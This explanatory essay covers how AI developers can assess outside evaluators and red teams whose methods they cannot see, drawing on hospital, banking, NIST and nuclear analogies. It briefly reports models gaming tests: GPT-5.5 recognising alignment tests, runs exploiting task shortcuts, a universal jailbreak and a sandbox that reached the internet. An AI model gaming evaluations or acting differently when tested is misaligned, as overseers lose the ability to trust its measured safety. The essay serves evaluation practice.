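# How AI developers check outside evaluators and red teams whose methods they cannot inspect

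## What developers buy from outside evaluators and what stays hidden

Companies that build large AI models (developers) let outside organisations (evaluators) test those models, usually before release. Evaluators may work for a fee, for free or for a government. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a company's network or talk a beginner through growing a pathogen. Others target the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitors meant to keep the model from doing such things for the wrong person. Red-teaming means attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures.

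Developers use outside evaluators' results when deciding whether and how to release a model, and governments consider them important too. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), nine countries and the European Union describe third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Yet a developer often receives a score or a list of findings without seeing the questions, software or computers used to produce it. Although the developer knows its own model better than anyone else does, it may be unable to tell whether the evaluation was any good.

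### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it with a given reliability. Donations fund METR, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models, along with the raw chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before answering.

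Apollo Research tests models for scheming, where a model hides its aims, and for sandbagging, where it deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a typical case. Apollo let GPT-5.5 understand that high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. There is reason to doubt this good result, because Apollo also read the model's reasoning and in 52% of those runs found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment. It found no such signs in the comparison runs.

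Irregular and Gray Swan work mainly on security. Irregular, founded in Tel Aviv in 2023, has about 45 employees and roughly $80 million of venture capital, according to The Indian Express. It typically tells a model to carry out a cyberattack inside a sandbox, a group of computers meant to be sealed off from the outside, and scores how well the model hacks the target. Some tasks are impossible, and for those Irregular scores the techniques the model tries. Gray Swan builds automated red-teaming tools. It tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads while it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 8.5% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of 1,810 attacks.

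The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has perhaps the widest range of the six. It tests models on cyber ranges (simulated networks built for attack exercises), red-teams safeguards, and has examined how easily a developer could monitor Astra's reasoning. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits both with work on capability assessments and on safeguards against biological misuse. Even a government needs the developer's consent for access. Anthropic had earlier given government researchers systems at several stages of development, but it kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

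### Three functions, and how much the developer sees in each

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), written for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, distinguishes three functions of outside testing: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum focuses on the access the evaluator needs. How much the developer can see depends on who designed the test.

In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own work. It may re-run the developer's tests, assess whether they measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning from results to a safety conclusion. Because the developer wrote the tests, it can follow nearly every step and dispute the evaluator's criticisms. When OpenAI estimated how dangerous someone could make its open-weight gpt-oss models by retraining them, it ran the expensive experiments itself and spent several weeks taking reviewers through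 the methods and results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest.

An outside reviewer asked to confirm a developer's conclusions may still find them poorly supported. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly. In a later review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and objected among other things to the sample size and framing of a survey on model use. Anthropic can check objections like these against its own survey.

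In robustness testing, which includes red-teaming and METR's task suites, the developer cannot see all of the evaluator's methods. The evaluator chooses them itself, and they are meant to differ from the developer's. The developer knows which model it handed over and gets a report, and it may also hold a log. Evaluators mostly reach a model through an API, an interface on the developer's own servers, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the developer could in principle watch everything that passes through it. OpenAI agrees, "where needed", to keep no such data. Even a complete log of the traffic would lack the answer key, the scoring code and the settings of the evaluator's network.

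Supplementation means bringing in expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The test is for internal use, so the developer can usually read all of it, but may not be able to judge it. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of experts try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and score how much the answers would help a novice. OpenAI has all the scores, but a company that needed to bring in biologists is not well placed to judge their work.

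The Frontier Model Forum says confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous level of capability, but suggests adding robustness testing for models near or past that level. Developers therefore rely most on robustness testing, the work they can inspect least, when the stakes are highest.

A good record in one function may also be weak evidence of skill in another. A LessWrong post, *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, separates analysing a company's evidence from generating new facts, and its author suspects the two take very different skills. An organisation that is excellent at finding flaws in a risk report may not be good at breaking into systems.

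### What the developer may not see

The most obvious hidden thing is the test items: the questions, tasks or attacks themselves.

The harness is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and limits, and it usually contains the scoring code. A harness that saves progress and retries failed actions can let a model finish a task that it never finishes in a simpler one. Elicitation, which is closely tied to the harness, is the evaluator's effort to bring out the model's best performance. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the budget in a cyber-range test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. If an evaluator had stopped at 10 million tokens without disclosing that limit, its result would have looked like the best the model could do.

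Scoring can change a result as much as effort does. METR first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Its staff then reviewed the successful runs and found that some had exploited shortcuts in the tests. When they stopped counting these runs as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. They could do this because they had the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did in each run. A developer with only the headline figure could not have known whether it counted such runs as successes.

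The developer may not know who did the testing, how skilled they were or how many hours they spent. It may also be unable to see the test environment (the computers and network in which the model ran) or whether a sandbox was really sealed.

### Why evaluators keep these things back

Most of the secrecy is reasonable, because a model can score well from memory if test items leak into its training data. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 model and the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark. The benchmark's creators ran o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one, because a developer might record any questions sent to its servers.

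A developer can also tune a model to a measure it knows about without seeing any test items. The same paper gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the US emissions test from inputs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and cut back the emission controls when no test was under way. The authors think Volkswagen probably could not have done this so precisely had it known less about the procedure. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it generally knows when one is happening and controls the model throughout.

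Some material is dangerous or classified. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon may contain parts of the attack or the weapon, and a government institute may be unable to show them to a private company.

The last reason is commercial. The attack library and the harness are much of what a testing firm sells, and a customer that could copy them might not come back. This applies more to Irregular or Gray Swan than to METR, which is funded by donations and publicly names the software framework and agent scaffolds it uses.

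Secrecy can also weaken the evaluation itself. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who realised, after an early audit by the group that became METR, that they could have helped the group find more if they had known its approach. Fear of contamination justifies hiding the questions, but it is a poor reason to hide how many attempts the model got, which version of it the evaluator tested, or whether the machine had internet access.

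### Four separate claims

When an evaluator delivers a result, it asks the developer to believe four things, any one of which can be false while the others are true.

1. The evaluator is competent. Its staff can draw out what a model is able to do, or attack it about as well as a real adversary would. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outside methods vary in quality and that people who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field are scarce.
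2. The measure is valid: it tracks the thing the evaluator says it tracks. Capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hunts for a hidden string on a target computer, might measure real offensive ability or might measure a knack for puzzles.
3. The evaluator did the work as described, on the stated model, with the stated effort and scoring. Someone who reads only the design of a test will miss errors here. The Forum says as much of its own methodology reviews, which cannot catch mistakes that emerge only when the test runs.
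4. The test environment was contained, so that nothing the model did reached the outside world.

Containment can fail even when a skilled firm runs a sensible test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a misconfiguration at Irregular let models reach the public internet. Such a failure can also undermine the second claim, because a model with internet access may look up an answer it was supposed to work out.

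Bucknall and colleagues list only two of the four assurances a developer needs from an evaluator: that it will stay within agreed bounds and that it will keep sensitive information secure. Both matter, but a developer could have both in full and still receive a worthless score.

### Why a clean report is a credence good

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. For example, when a termite inspector reports no termites, the homeowner cannot tell whether there are none or the inspector never looked under the floor. If the floor gave way years later, that would suggest the inspection was poor, but a sound floor is little evidence that it was thorough.

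A red-team report that lists no serious failures may mean that the model is safe or that the search was weak. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that even expert teams might miss new methods of attack, and that the most dangerous ones may emerge only after release, when many different people are trying to attack the model.

UK AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that UK AISI could not properly test that final version. OpenAI could confirm the original jailbreak by running it, but the later all-clear is only as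 reliable as the search for jailbreaks that produced it.

How much a clean report should lower a developer's estimate of risk depends on the evaluator's sensitivity, the share of real flaws it finds. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguards have one serious flaw, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. With prior chance p and sensitivity s, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean report is p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p). A clean report from an evaluator that finds 90% of such flaws lowers the estimate from 50% to about 9%. If the evaluator finds only 20%, the estimate falls to about 44%, which is hardly worth the fee. The two evaluators could submit identical clean reports, so the developer cannot work out s from the report alone.

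## How buyers in other fields test products they cannot open

A buyer that keeps good records can sometimes measure a product's sensitivity for itself. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan did this for a hospital alarm and found it much less accurate than the vendor had reported. Banks, British nuclear operators and the US government's testers of face recognition software have found other ways to judge products or work they cannot fully inspect.

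### Hospitals and the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

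Hospitals relied on Epic's own account of how well its sepsis model worked. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the Michigan researchers' complaint about an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". The researchers described their study as the first independent validation of the tool.

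Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model without needing to look inside it. They compared its scores with what happened to each patient in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They chose their own definition of sepsis, which counted a stay if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or had a diagnostic code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By that definition, 2,552 stays, about 7%, involved sepsis.

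The area under the curve came out at 0.63. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. The totals that Wong and colleagues published are enough to fill in every kind of right and wrong answer at that threshold (some of the cells below come from subtraction):

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
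| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis alarm caught 33% of sepsis cases. It went off in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A doctor who responded only to each patient's first alert would have to examine eight people to find one case. A doctor who re-examined patients every time their score passed 6 would have to examine 109 to find one who developed sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

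The bottom row matters most for anyone who buys red-teaming, because "no alert" is the hospital's equivalent of a clean report. A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% before checking the alarm and 5.4% if there was no alert. The absence of an alert therefore gave doctors very little information, and Michigan could find that out only because it had counted the 1,709 cases that the alarm missed.

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the company had in effect built a tool to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a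 clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis had little clinical use.

Epic objected, among other things, that the study used a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alerts. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have caught fewer than 33% of cases, and the area under the curve already accounts for every possible threshold. Epic's objection that hospitals must tune the model before using it is stronger. If tuning includes refitting the model to local patients, a tuned version might have scored better.

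Both sides also cited the 183 patients with sepsis whom the alarm flagged and clinicians had not treated promptly. Wong and colleagues pointed out that they were only 7% of all cases. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic's spokesperson presented them as people whom the hospital might otherwise have missed. Both readings are fair, and a hospital has to decide whether flagging those 183 patients justifies nearly 7,000 alerts. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That study measured a different outcome, and the reduction could have other causes.

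In its reply, Epic denied that the model was a black box, saying that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems. If so, hospitals had the formula for years but learned how badly it ranked their patients only when somebody compared its scores with outcomes.

Later work mostly supports the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and arrives at 0.65. Results differed a great deal between hospitals, and a heterogeneity index of 99.7% means almost none of that variation was due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers from Michigan and two other universities found the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people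 with several illnesses at once.

Another Michigan team showed that a tool's score can depend heavily on when its predictions are made. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the team's analysis of 77,000 adult patients. When the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when the team used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model had been picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicions. A hospital that tested the model on complete records would have seen an excellent score, even though the model gave doctors almost no new information.

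In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can refit to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, so this time the results supported Epic's figures. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

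A hospital would still have been unwise to skip its own test. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases than it expected. At thresholds chosen to catch 60%, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Measured accuracy also depends on whether each hospital stay or each prediction is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an area under the curve for the new version of 0.86 by hospital stay and 0.62 by prediction. When each prediction was counted, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

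This testing required no unusual methods, but it did take analysts and time. In an editorial published with the 2021 study, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente argued that health systems must support data scientists who can do it. They worried that more complex models might make local checking impossible. Published tests have also come long after hospitals began using the models. Epic's first model was in use for about three years before the Michigan study. By August 2025, the rebuilt model had reached 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The first validation of the rebuilt model across several health systems appeared in February 2026.

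### Banks and vendor models

Banks buy models that estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or how much a trading desk might lose in a day. Vendors often keep the code secret. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies expected banks to apply the same principles to vendor models as to their own, with some changes to the process (OCC 2011).

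A bank was supposed to first ask the vendor how the model worked, what it was designed for, how it had performed in tests and where it was likely to fail. The bank then had to validate its own use of the model. Because it might never see the code, the supervisors suggested relying more on two techniques that need only inputs and outputs.

One method is sensitivity analysis, in which the bank changes the inputs, including to extreme values, and checks whether the outputs respond sensibly. ("Sensitivity" here does not mean the share of flaws a test finds.) A model of loan defaults that rated borrowers as safer when their debts rose would fail this test, and the bank would not need to read its code to find out. The other method is benchmarking, in which the bank runs a different model on the same cases and investigates where the two disagree. The supervisors counted a close match as evidence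 for the model. But two models built on the same bad data can easily agree, and the supervisors warned that a match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

Banks also had to compare the model's forecasts with their actual results. The usual method is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the model's builders did not use. Suppose a model forecasts that a trading desk's losses will exceed $10 million on 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the bank should see two or three such losses. If it sees twelve, it can tell that the model is wrong without inspecting the code. The supervisors added that a bank should check whether these losses come in clusters, since a model can forecast the right number of large losses and still fail in every crisis.

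The guidance also covered dependence on the vendor. A bank was to keep "as much knowledge in-house as possible" in case either side ended the contract or the vendor went out of business, and to have a contingency plan for losing the product. *Validating Vendor Models*, by the consultancy RiskSpan, says that a bank can rebuild a simple tool in a spreadsheet but may be unable to reproduce a complex market-risk model without in-house expertise. RiskSpan may have an interest in saying so, though the point is plausible.

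On 17 April 2026, US supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which drops the advice about in-house knowledge and losing the vendor. Under the new text, it is still sound practice to understand a vendor's model, validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the new text should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

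The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-moving to cover. They plan to ask for public comment on how banks use it. The most useful banking guidance for an AI company therefore comes from a withdrawn document. The reasons for the old advice are as good as they were, but supervisors' guidance is weaker evidence than the sepsis studies. It records what experienced people thought prudent, without showing how many bad vendor models banks caught by following it.

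The 2011 text is most helpful on what to do when a bank cannot back-test a model, perhaps because it has too little data. The supervisors required the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations and make sure that senior managers knew about them when they used its results. For forecasts that take years to check, the bank had to track early warning signs in the meantime, without treating them as a replacement for the full test.

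### NIST's face recognition tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests vendors' face recognition software without being told how the algorithms work and without showing the vendors the test photographs.

NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes the procedure. A developer signs an agreement and wraps its software in a standard interface that NIST publishes, so NIST's computers can call any company's product the same way. The developer runs a validation package to confirm that everything works, then encrypts the software and sends it in. Participation is free and open to companies from any country.

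NIST then runs the software on its own images. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) says these include visa photos, mugshots, webcam images, selfies, candid photos and images of child exploitation, which pose different problems for an algorithm. NIST's Patrick Grother told the outlet that using images the developers had never seen was the "gold standard" because it left fewer opportunities to cheat.

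NIST also does not let software be trained on or adapted to its images, since customers nearly always use such software exactly as it arrives. In several of its tests, NIST accepts only one submission from each participant every four months. This limit probably helps keep the images useful, because a company learns a little about them from every score it gets back.

NIST can use this method to compare products whose workings it has never seen. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a December 2019 report that measured differences between demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms. A single customer could hardly have done that, since it would have needed access to all the algorithms and a very large collection of labelled photographs. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, many buyers treat a NIST evaluation as a minimum,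 and some contracts require one.

A customer still has to run its own checks on an algorithm with a good NIST result. Buyers differ in how many false matches they can tolerate, whether a person reviews the results, and how often the person in front of the camera is in the database. An algorithm that works well for unlocking a door may work poorly for finding a suspect in a crowd. Hospitals had the same difficulty setting Epic's threshold, which has to fit each site's patients and staff.

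AI evaluation has no equivalent arrangement for testing evaluators. NIST can run a face recognition algorithm millions of times on pictures of people whose identities it already knows. But much of what a developer buys from a red team is the judgment of skilled people, who cannot repeat their work a million times and may notice that they are being tested. This kind of testing would work better for an evaluator's automated tools, which a developer could in principle run on prepared cases without reading the code.

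### Nuclear operators as intelligent customers

A nuclear operator buys a lot of specialist work and often cannot judge what it receives. If a contractor handed over every drawing and calculation for a cooling system, an operator without engineers who understand such systems would be no better off than if the contractor had kept them secret. OpenAI was in a similar position with its panel of biology experts.

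In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds that primary responsibility for safety rests with the licensee, the company that holds the site's nuclear licence. The licensee is still responsible for the plant's safety if a contractor gets an analysis wrong.

A licensee must therefore be an "intelligent customer", which means it has to know why it needs the work, specify what it wants, supervise the contractor and review the result. If it hires a firm to work out whether a pipe would survive an earthquake, someone at the licensee must be able to ask about the assumed ground movement and notice an answer that looks too good. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) is the regulator's guide for inspectors who assess this.

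ONR counts the intelligent customer function as part of the core safety capability that a licensee needs to keep control of nuclear safety at all times. Contractors can perform this function if the licensee has put them through its own induction and competency checks and they work under its arrangements much as staff do. An expert who is paid by the firm under review and goes back to it afterwards would be a poor choice, because in practice they would be working for that firm.

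The industry has turned this into a planning exercise. The Nuclear Institute's *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025) has companies define which nuclear work is core and which they can outsource, record the posts and roles they need, and then set how many people those require and with what competencies. The obvious cost is salaries for people whose knowledge overlaps with what the company already buys. That overlap makes their jobs tempting to cut, particularly in a company that has had no accidents, so it helps if a regulator asks about them.

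It is hard to say how well the duty works. An operator cannot grade its contractors by counting serious nuclear accidents, the way Michigan graded an alarm by counting sepsis cases, because such accidents are so rare. The nuclear approach is to put skilled people close to the work, because outcomes would come too late and too seldom to judge it by. AI developers worried about catastrophic misuse are in much the same position, so the nuclear case may be the closest fit of the four, even though it has the least measurement behind it.

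### Own data, known outcomes and retained skill

Michigan's test relied on data from the hospital's own patients, knowledge of which of them had sepsis, and people who could match the data to those outcomes. The other fields use some or all of these three things.

A buyer needs to test a product on its own data because the product's accuracy changes from place to place. Even Epic's improved model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory. For an AI developer, this would mean using test cases that resemble its own models, safeguards and likely attackers. A red team's success against another company's chatbot is weaker evidence than success on those cases.

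A buyer can judge a product's quality from its outcomes without having to assess its method. Michigan did not have to show that Epic had chosen the wrong inputs, and NIST does not have to explain why an algorithm confuses two faces. This approach suits a developer whose evaluator refuses to discuss its harness. One drawback is that the vendor cannot tell from a bad score what to fix.

Testing a product takes skill, which is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the results. Other hospitals had patient records too and, according to Epic, the formula, yet for about three years nobody published an independent check. Someone had to see that Epic's definition of sepsis was a poor one for the purpose and that scores from after the start of treatment should not count. Bank supervisors call this kind of criticism "effective challenge". In the Federal Reserve text, the term applies only to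 criticism from people with enough expertise and independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed.

### Outcomes that a developer never learns

"Sepsis is something we can know occurs with certainty after the fact," Singh said. An AI developer may never learn which dangerous ability a test missed, so it can use only part of the hospitals' method.

A developer can fill in the top row of the Michigan table for an outside evaluator by trying to reproduce its reported findings. If a red team reports 20 jailbreaks and the developer can reproduce 18, then 90% of the findings are real. The developer cannot fill in the bottom row, because nobody has a list of the jailbreaks that the red team failed to find. With only the top row, Michigan would have known that 12% of alerts were correct, but it would not have known about the 1,709 missed cases or been able to calculate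 the 33%.

Developers do learn about some outcomes after release, for example when a stranger publishes an attack that the red team missed. A lack of such reports shows little, because someone who used a model to help build a weapon would try to hide it, and a developer cannot establish the truth about every conversation as Michigan did about every admission. The hospital could also wait for its data, but a developer that has already published a model's weights cannot take them back when the outcome becomes clear.

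A developer also has far fewer cases than Michigan, which had 2,552 patients with sepsis and one fixed product to judge. A developer releases a handful of major models a year, and both the models and the evaluator's methods change between releases, so past performance quickly goes out of date. For example, anyone who judged Epic's new model in 2026 by the 2021 study would have been wrong about it.

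The hospitals' outcomes were less certain than Singh's remark suggests, which weakens the contrast. For the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so they could not count patients whom nobody treated, including those missed by both the doctors and the alarm. The researchers also acknowledged that alerts might have prompted some of the orders, which would have made the alarm look better than it was. Following Epic's advice, they excluded patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, an exclusion that removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Hospitals therefore have a mild version of the developer's problem, and it is worst for the cases that everyone overlooks.

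When buyers would not otherwise learn whether an evaluator's results were right, they can create their own checks. Forensic laboratories slip mock cases with known answers into their analysts' ordinary work, and researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat had a second team repeat some of the readings that pollution auditors had taken. Mock cases can show that an evaluator misses real flaws, while repeats are better at exposing careless or invented work, because a second team using the same method may overlook the same things. A developer could plant flaws to begin filling in the bottom row of the table, but only for the kinds of flaw someone has thought to plant.

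## What testing ability a developer needs in-house

Planting flaws and repeating an evaluator's work both take skilled staff, and few developers can afford enough of them to check everything they buy. The largest companies have an advantage because they already have internal testing teams. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), such teams typically assess both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and outside evaluators supplement their testing. A smaller company may employ nobody who can tell a good biology evaluation from a bad one, so it has to work out where that lack of expertise would do the most harm.

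### Where a wrong answer would go unnoticed

For each risk area, a developer can start by estimating how much its release decision depends on the evaluator. One way is to ask whether the developer would have made the same decision if the evaluator had reported the opposite result. If so, the decision depends very little on the evaluator.

A developer whose release rules refer to test results depends heavily on whoever runs the tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, puts a model in a dangerous tier for cyber offence if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For models that could help novices build biological weapons, one condition of release is that thousands of hours of red-teaming find no universal jailbreak. A developer that adopts this condition releases its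 model partly because red-teamers looked for such a jailbreak and failed to find one.

The developer needs to know whether its staff would notice a wrong score. Staff can test themselves by writing down, before the evaluator's report arrives, what score they expect and how far the reported score would have to differ before they questioned it. If nobody can do this, the company would probably accept whatever score the evaluator reported.

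It also matters whether a second source exists, and whether its methods differ from the evaluator's.

Larkfield is an invented company with 120 staff that is about to release a model through an API. Its answers might look like this:

| Risk area (invented example) | How far release rests on the evaluator | Would Larkfield notice a wrong answer? | Second source | What Larkfield keeps in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
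| Cyber | Heavily: a high score on the evaluator's cyber range would restrict access | Partly: two security engineers would question a very low score, but they have never seen the range | Public hacking exercises, which are easier | An engineer who can inspect networks and logs |
| Biology | Almost entirely: one consultancy's score decides whether extra filters go on | No: it employs no biologist | None | A part-time virologist |
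| Autonomy | Slightly: the model fails tasks far below the company's limit | Yes: staff use it for long coding jobs every day | Published scores for similar models | Nothing beyond existing staff |
| Safeguards | Heavily: release requires a report with no serious jailbreak | Only for the jailbreaks in the report, which staff can reproduce | A second red team, for a fee | One person who regularly attacks the safeguards |

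Larkfield should hire the virologist before it spends money on autonomy tests. Its software engineers already know how to build those tests, so autonomy is where an outside evaluator is least likely to mislead the company. The table will also need updating as Larkfield's models change. If the next model comes close to the company's autonomy limit, much more will depend on the evaluator that tests autonomy.

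### Why a buyer needs to do some of the work itself

If Larkfield waits for the biology report and then pays a consultant to read it, it may not be able to make good use of the findings. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it, depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite evidence that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also cite research showing that firms that do their own research make better use of outside knowledge.

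They doubt that a firm can buy this ability when it needs it, because much of the relevant knowledge is specific to the firm. New technical staff can take a long time to become useful. A virologist hired the week the report arrives may know the pathogen very well but not know that Larkfield's model refuses one phrasing of a question and answers another.

A developer that waits also risks what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognize the signs that it is falling behind, and catching up gets more expensive. It needs some expertise to judge the value of gaining more. This is probably the best reason for a developer to start building testing ability before any release depends on it.

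The argument in *Absorptive Capacity* was about innovation, though, and the article tests it indirectly. It relates firms' research spending to how much there is to learn in their industry and how hard it is to learn, but doesn't check whether firms with laboratories judge their suppliers better. Over 10,000 publications cited the idea in about 20 years, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, but those citations are not evidence that it holds for AI evaluators.

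Research on firms that both make and buy the same input is closer to the developer's problem. Carmakers often make some of the components they also buy, and restaurant chains run some branches and franchise others. Puranam, Gulati and Bhattacharya, in *How Much to Make and How Much to Buy?*, point out that a firm that makes some of an input learns what good performance looks like and what it costs, so it can monitor its suppliers better. They expect the benefit to be larger when effort or cost is hard to measure, as it is in red-teaming. The firm can also judge its own unit by comparing it with outside suppliers.

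Their model gives the cheapest share to make in-house. In its simplified form, the share is

x = 1/2 + δ / (2(s + κ)).

Here δ is the basic cost advantage of making over buying, negative if buying is cheaper. κ measures how much each source improves the other, and s measures how quickly costs rise as the firm relies more on either source. When s + κ is 10, the firm should make 10% and buy 90% if buying is cheaper by 8, and buy everything if buying is cheaper by 10 or more. A developer can therefore have good reason to keep a little work in-house even when specialists do it more cheaply, unless the cost gap is too large.

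This is a formal model without data, and firms may have other reasons for both making and buying. Parmigiani (2007), in *Why do firms both make and buy?*, surveyed small manufacturers and found support for parts of three theories. *How does concurrent sourcing affect performance?* suggests that managers consider doing both when they are uncertain about performance, but offers this as a proposition for others to study.

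A developer can also easily mistake two different jobs for the same one. Puranam and his co-authors mention trucking companies that use their own drivers for routes that start and end at company depots and hire outsiders for the rest. Krzeminska, Hoetker and Mellewigt (2010) argue that researchers have used different ideas of what counts as the "same" input, which may explain why some of their results seem to conflict. Similarly, a developer whose in-house red team only types trick questions into a chatbot will learn little about how hard it is to attack an agent inside a simulated company network. The team has to do some of the same kind of work the developer pays outsiders to do.

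### Cost, duplication and the outsider's fresh view

One objection to in-house testing is that the developer pays twice for the same work. It hired an evaluator because experts are scarce, and a virologist who joins one developer can't work for an evaluator that might have served ten. This objection seems right for areas like autonomy at Larkfield, where little depends on the outside result. Where a release depends on one evaluator, the in-house team can still keep the cost down by repeating only a small part of the evaluator's work.

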